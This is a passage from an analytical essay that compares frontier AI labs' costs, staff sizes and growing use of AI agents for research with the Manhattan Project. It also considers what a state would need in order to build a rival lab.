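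Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total costs were hundreds of times higher. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that the company and its parent, a hedge fund, had servers that cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. Not all of that should be charged to V3, because the same machines trained other models, served users and may have done work for the hedge fund. SemiAnalysis also estimated the number of chips from outside the company, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that number.

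DeepSeek later reported, in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, that turning V3 into R1, its reasoning model, cost $294,000. Adding that to the V3 figure still gives less than $6 million, but this total again excludes the cost of the earlier research.

The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax are more informative. Z.ai's research and development spending in 2024 was more than fifty times DeepSeek's figure for V3, and MiniMax's was more than thirty times that figure. According to Awesome Capital, 58% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025 went to compute for developing and training models. Neither company had a better model than DeepSeek's at the time, so DeepSeek's whole research program probably did not cost much less than $100 million.

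The same gap exists at the leading labs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on working out what to train rather than on the final training runs of models it released.

### Which conclusions depend on the conversion

The table shows whether several common claims about the size of AI spending hold under each of the four conversions. The lab figures are gross costs unless otherwise stated in the claim.

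| Claim | Consumer prices | GDP price index | Wages | GDP share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US investment in AI exceeds the bomb's peak year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equipment under construction for OpenAI and Anthropic exceeds the bomb's peak year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's operating loss in 2026 is far below the bomb's cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI or Anthropic alone spends more in a year than the bomb's peak year | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
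| Anthropic spent more in nine months than the whole bomb project | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's yearly research cost exceeds the bomb's peak year | Unclear | Probably | No | No |

The most disputed claim is the one about a single lab's yearly spending, and both sides can be right. OpenAI and Anthropic each buy more goods, services and labor in a year than the Army did for the bomb project in 1944, but each takes up a smaller share of the American economy than the project did at its peak. The GDP price index or wages are better for comparing how much one organization can build, and GDP share is better for comparing how great a sacrifice the country is making.

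The claim about nine months of spending is weak because the two amounts are so close. Anthropic's $34.5 billion is 15% above the bomb's cost if we adjust for inflation with the GDP price index, and 10% below it if we use consumer prices. Counting the Manhattan Project's costs through 1946 instead of 1945 changes the bomb's cost by about as much.

The choice of cost figure can matter more than the choice of conversion method. The four methods give costs for the bomb that differ by a factor of ten, while Anthropic's gross cost in the first half of 2026 was about 25 times its net cost.

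## Whether a small staff means an AI lab is easy to organize

Anthropic has only about 5,300 staff, but that does not by itself show that a frontier lab needs little organizational capacity, meaning the ability to recruit, direct and coordinate skilled people on a complex technical task. If labs needed little of it, a government or investor with enough money could set up a rival without much trouble.

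The inference depends on three assumptions:

- A few thousand people are easier to recruit than a hundred thousand.
- They are also easier to direct.
- The payroll covers most of the work that someone copying the lab would have to organize.

The most plausible assumption is that a small staff is easier to direct. A workforce of 125,310 has about 560 times as many pairs of people who might need to talk to each other as a workforce of 5,300. But a carpenter at Hanford had no reason to consult a magnet operator in Tennessee, and secrecy rules kept most workers from knowing what they were building. At an AI lab, many teams change the same model, so one team's new training data can undo another team's improvement. Five thousand people with such closely linked work are probably harder to direct than five thousand builders, though surely easier to direct than the whole Manhattan Project.

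### What an employee costs

Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Divided by its September headcount, that is about $595,000 per person for six months, or $1.2 million a year. This works out to about $100,000 a month, similar to the figure in Hale (2026), *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

The real cost per employee was higher, because Anthropic had fewer employees in the spring than in September. If its staff grew steadily after the end of 2024, it averaged between 3,270 employees (growth by a constant percentage) and 4,050 (growth by a constant number of people) over the half-year. At those staff sizes, the cost per employee was $1.6 million to $1.9 million a year.

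| | Anthropic, January–June 2026 | OpenAI's UK arm, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff | 3,270–4,050 (estimate) | 110 |
| Yearly cost per employee | $1.6–1.9 million | £2.3 million (about $3 million) |
| Part of the cost that is shares | At least 60% | 65% |

Ingham reports an average salary of about £794,000 at OpenAI's UK arm, before any share awards. The UK arm is too small to represent the whole company, however, and its staff work on both research and sales.

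The share awards make it hard to use these figures to measure how scarce the staff are. Anthropic's personnel expenses rose almost sixfold in a year, according to EconoTimes, while its staff grew perhaps two and a half times. Much of the difference probably reflects the rising value of Anthropic's shares, so an employee who costs $1.9 million is not necessarily twice as hard to replace as one who cost half as much a year earlier.

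Even so, the gap with the bomb project is very large. A Hanford laborer working 54 hours a week would earn roughly $68,000 to $78,000 a year at today's wages. At that rate, Anthropic's personnel budget would pay for 80,000 to 93,000 laborers, about as many as the Manhattan Project employed in August 1945. During the war, Groves had to approve any salary above $9,000, about three times a laborer's pay. An equivalent rule today would cover most of Anthropic's staff.

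### Rare people or ordinary ones

Whether a newcomer would find this small, expensive staff easier to assemble than a large ordinary one depends mostly on who the newcomer is.

A rich company in California can find many of the people it needs within an hour's drive, and it doesn't have to build a town for them. State law voids most agreements that would stop them from leaving a competitor to join it. The company can also offer shares, which cost little cash at the start and may become very valuable. Once hired, these people tend to stay much longer than the construction workers at Hanford did.

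Even a small staff can be hard to recruit, because so few candidates have done the work before. A newcomer that wanted a thousand of the 20,900 technical staff in Zeki's count would need about one in 21, whereas the Manhattan Project at its peak needed about one in 430 employed American civilians. The project could also train many of its plant operators on the job, but a newcomer has no frontier training run on which its staff could learn.

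A government would have more trouble recruiting researchers than a company would, because it has no shares to offer and ordinary US federal salaries stop at around $200,000. It could pay more through contractors, as Groves did in the Manhattan Project. In wartime it might also control where people work, as the United States did with electricians. But officials can check an electrician's wiring much more easily than they can tell whether a reluctant researcher is holding back good ideas. Hymans's argument that professional pride motivates scientists would apply fully here.

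The assumption about recruiting holds for only some newcomers. A lab with a small staff needs much less housing and hiring, but it spends the money it saves competing for people whom other labs badly want to keep.

### Work that the labs' models do

Headcount is a poor measure of labor when AI does much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

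The research itself is moving in the same direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sorts the company's AI research into types of work and rates how far Claude had automated each. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February (胡, 2026, *AI正自主制造下一代AI？*, a Chinese news article). Claude did none of the work fully on its own. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, and they may share Claude's blind spots.

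The same article reports that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. If that many run day and night, they log as many hours as 126,000 people on 40-hour weeks, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. This isn't a real count of labor, because an agent can spend an hour waiting for a program to finish or doing something nobody would have paid a person to do. But a payroll of 5,300 leaves out whatever work the agents do.

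OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, though they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent computing a day. At that rate, 250 workdays would cost $5.75 million, nearly twice what OpenAI's UK arm spent on an average employee.

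This spending appears in a lab's compute bill, not its headcount, and is growing quickly. Emberson calculates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would mean a 4,000-fold increase.

### How much labor the agents replace

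AI agents do best when someone has already fixed the goal and the way to score it. Anthropic had a team of agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

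Inventing a new method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models' best attempts achieved only 15% of that technique's performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

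The size of the boost to human workers depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Median output that Anthropic researchers estimated for themselves, March 2026 | 4 times | Working without AI |
| Speed on one fixed research task | 1.8 times | Using an older model |
| Anthropic's pace of model improvement, due to AI alone | About 1.7 times | An estimate of the pace without AI |

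Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects the true boost in March was somewhat below fourfold. Much of the extra code has little value. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that AI lets people generate low-value code very easily, and guesses that even a 90% share of AI-written code would mean less than a doubling of engineers' productivity.

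Some simple arithmetic explains how so much code can produce so little speed. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8.

The remaining half, which includes choosing problems, waiting for experiments and reviewing results, limits the gain. A reader commenting on a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, adds that if coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, code output could not have doubled. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now produce a lot of code they would once have skipped.

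The third row of the table comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models. Everyone had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the experiment covered only one task and had no group working without AI.

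The last row rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and the pace with AI was about 1.7 times that (2 divided by 1.2). Outsiders can't check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

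If Anthropic has about 4,000 people outside sales, multiplying by 1.7 gives the equivalent of 6,800 people, and multiplying by eight gives 32,000. The lower number may be too low, since doubling a research staff usually less than doubles its progress. Even the upper number is only about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's peak, so counting AI labor doesn't close the gap, though it does show that payroll is a misleading measure.

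AI labor also doesn't explain why labs were small to begin with. OpenAI built GPT-4 with a few hundred employees before coding agents existed. Anthropic's staff has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, while Claude was taking over its coding, so agents have added to human labor so far without reducing headcount.

A new lab can rent good AI agents from the day it opens, which no lab could do in 2023. But the leading labs use their best models internally before releasing them. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that this early access and large budgets for running agents could widen the leaders' advantage. If so, hiring 5,000 equally talented people would no longer be enough to match a leading lab.

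### Results that did not match size

Meta had far more money than most of its rivals and still fell behind in 2025. It made about $70 billion in capital expenditures that year. In April it released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers, and it postponed the largest version. Two months later it agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new AI group. Meta also offered researchers at other labs unusually large pay packages.

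The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth on its overall index with a score of 52, according to R&D World. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tied at 57, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. Meta was nearly back at the frontier of public models, though Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it was not releasing.

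DeepSeek started with a much smaller staff. Its report on the V3 model lists roughly 200 contributors. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he hired mainly recent graduates of Chinese universities, which counts against the idea that a lab needs people who have already trained a frontier model elsewhere. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits DeepSeek's and Meta's open models with narrowing the gap on benchmarks, but not in support for business customers.

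Both cases fit the claim that a lab's size is a poor guide to its results, but they differ on how much a lab needs experienced people, who are scarce. Meta recovered after spending heavily on them, while DeepSeek did well without many.

These two companies are weak evidence for several reasons. Much of Meta's computing served its social networks, so its total spending is a poor measure of what its AI researchers had. DeepSeek had a small staff, but its stock of equipment was less small if SemiAnalysis's estimate is roughly right. It was also matching what the leading labs had already built, which tests an organization differently from building it first.

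The date of the comparison matters too. In the summer of 2025, Meta would have looked like a large effort that had failed, but a year later it might have looked like a successful recovery. A historian judging North Korea's nuclear program after its first nine years would also have wrongly called it a failure.

Small labs that failed are also easy to forget. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 with a few dozen employees, and Microsoft hired most of them in March 2024. If ten small companies try to reach the frontier and one succeeds, its size will look like an advantage to anyone who has never heard of the other nine. Seventeen bomb programs were too few to separate the effects of management from those of outside pressure, and two AI companies chosen for their striking stories are far weaker evidence.

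### What a state would have to bring inside

A lab can stay small because prices and contracts coordinate most of the work it depends on. No one at Anthropic has to decide how many electricians should work in Texas next month or how a chip factory in Taiwan should schedule its machines. People who aren't on the lab's payroll do most of the work, but this hardly matters for a company with willing suppliers.

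Franzen reports that cloud companies have sometimes been unwilling to sell Anthropic as much computing as it wanted, and that its contracts don't guarantee delivery on its preferred schedule. A lab can also depend heavily on one supplier. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft about 81% of its cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A lab can spread the risk over several suppliers, and PitchBook raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5 to 8 after the SpaceX deal became public. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic from any single one, but not from losing access to the whole market.

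A state could lose that access through an embargo, or give much of it up to keep a project secret.

| Need | A private lab | A state under embargo | A secret state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rents or buys them | Must make them or smuggle them | Can buy them, but large orders attract attention |
| Construction | Leaves it to data center companies | Uses its own builders | Needs builders it can vet |
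| Power | Buys it through contracts | Can use its own grid | Must hide the demand or build its own plants |
| Security | Protects its models and offices | Also guards its supply routes | Guards every site and screens every worker |
| Researchers | Recruits worldwide | Loses many foreign candidates | Hires only people who can get clearance |

Constructing all 7.4 gigawatts of Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project at once would take 37,000 people, not far below the peak at Hanford, if it needed as many builders per gigawatt as the Abilene site. The project would also need a staff the size of Anthropic's. Making its own chips would add about 12,000 people if it needed only as many factory workers as TSMC had on AI chips in 2024. The total is roughly 54,000, more than two-fifths of the Manhattan Project's peak, not counting power plant construction, guards or the companies that make chip-making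 machines.

Those machines are probably the hardest part to replace. ASML is the only company that sells the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on a network of specialized suppliers. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since 2022. Chinese chipmakers have had to use older machines, even though China has a huge electronics industry and generous state funding. A smaller country under the same restrictions would be much worse off.

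Secrecy is hard to maintain even with plenty of money and chips. Hanford was in a remote desert, and the government could control what newspapers printed about it. Satellites can now photograph a large data center during construction. A government could hide its work inside commercial data centers, but their owners would have to know something about it. It could also build many small sites, but these would need more guards and staff, and the connections between the chips would be slower.

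A state willing to trail the leaders could manage with much less. A project a tenth as large would need about 3,700 builders, and it could start from models that DeepSeek and others have published. South Africa's nuclear program was small for much the same reason. The number of people needed to copy last year's model is therefore a poor estimate of how many it would take to gain the lead.

### Evidence that would decide the question

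The most useful evidence would be a list of every organization that set out to train a frontier model, with each one added when it starts so that failures are included. Researchers would record the money, compute, staff and experienced hires each entrant had at the start, and measure how many months it trailed the best public model after one, two and three years. The claim that labs are easy to organize would be well supported if most entrants with enough money and chips caught up using fewer than a thousand people. If most of them failed, that would show that money and a small staff are not enough.

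Departures, such as those from DeepMind, are another way to test whether experience is as scarce as the high pay suggests. If labs that lose a large part of their senior staff keep up their pace, experience is less scarce than that, but if their models fall behind a year later, the pay reflects experience that newcomers would struggle to replace. Researchers would have to account for people who leave because a lab is already falling behind.

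For AI labor, the labs could extend METR's experiment to more kinds of research and include a group that works without AI. This would show how many people a lab would need if it had no agents. A second experiment could compare the public models that a newcomer can rent with the unreleased models that leading labs use, to measure the newcomer's disadvantage.

Dependence on suppliers is the hardest to test, because no lab will give up its suppliers to run an experiment. The closest thing to such an experiment is China's progress under the chip restrictions. Researchers could count how many engineers, builders and factory workers Chinese companies add for each unit of computing they can no longer buy. That would show how much buying from suppliers keeps a lab's staff small.
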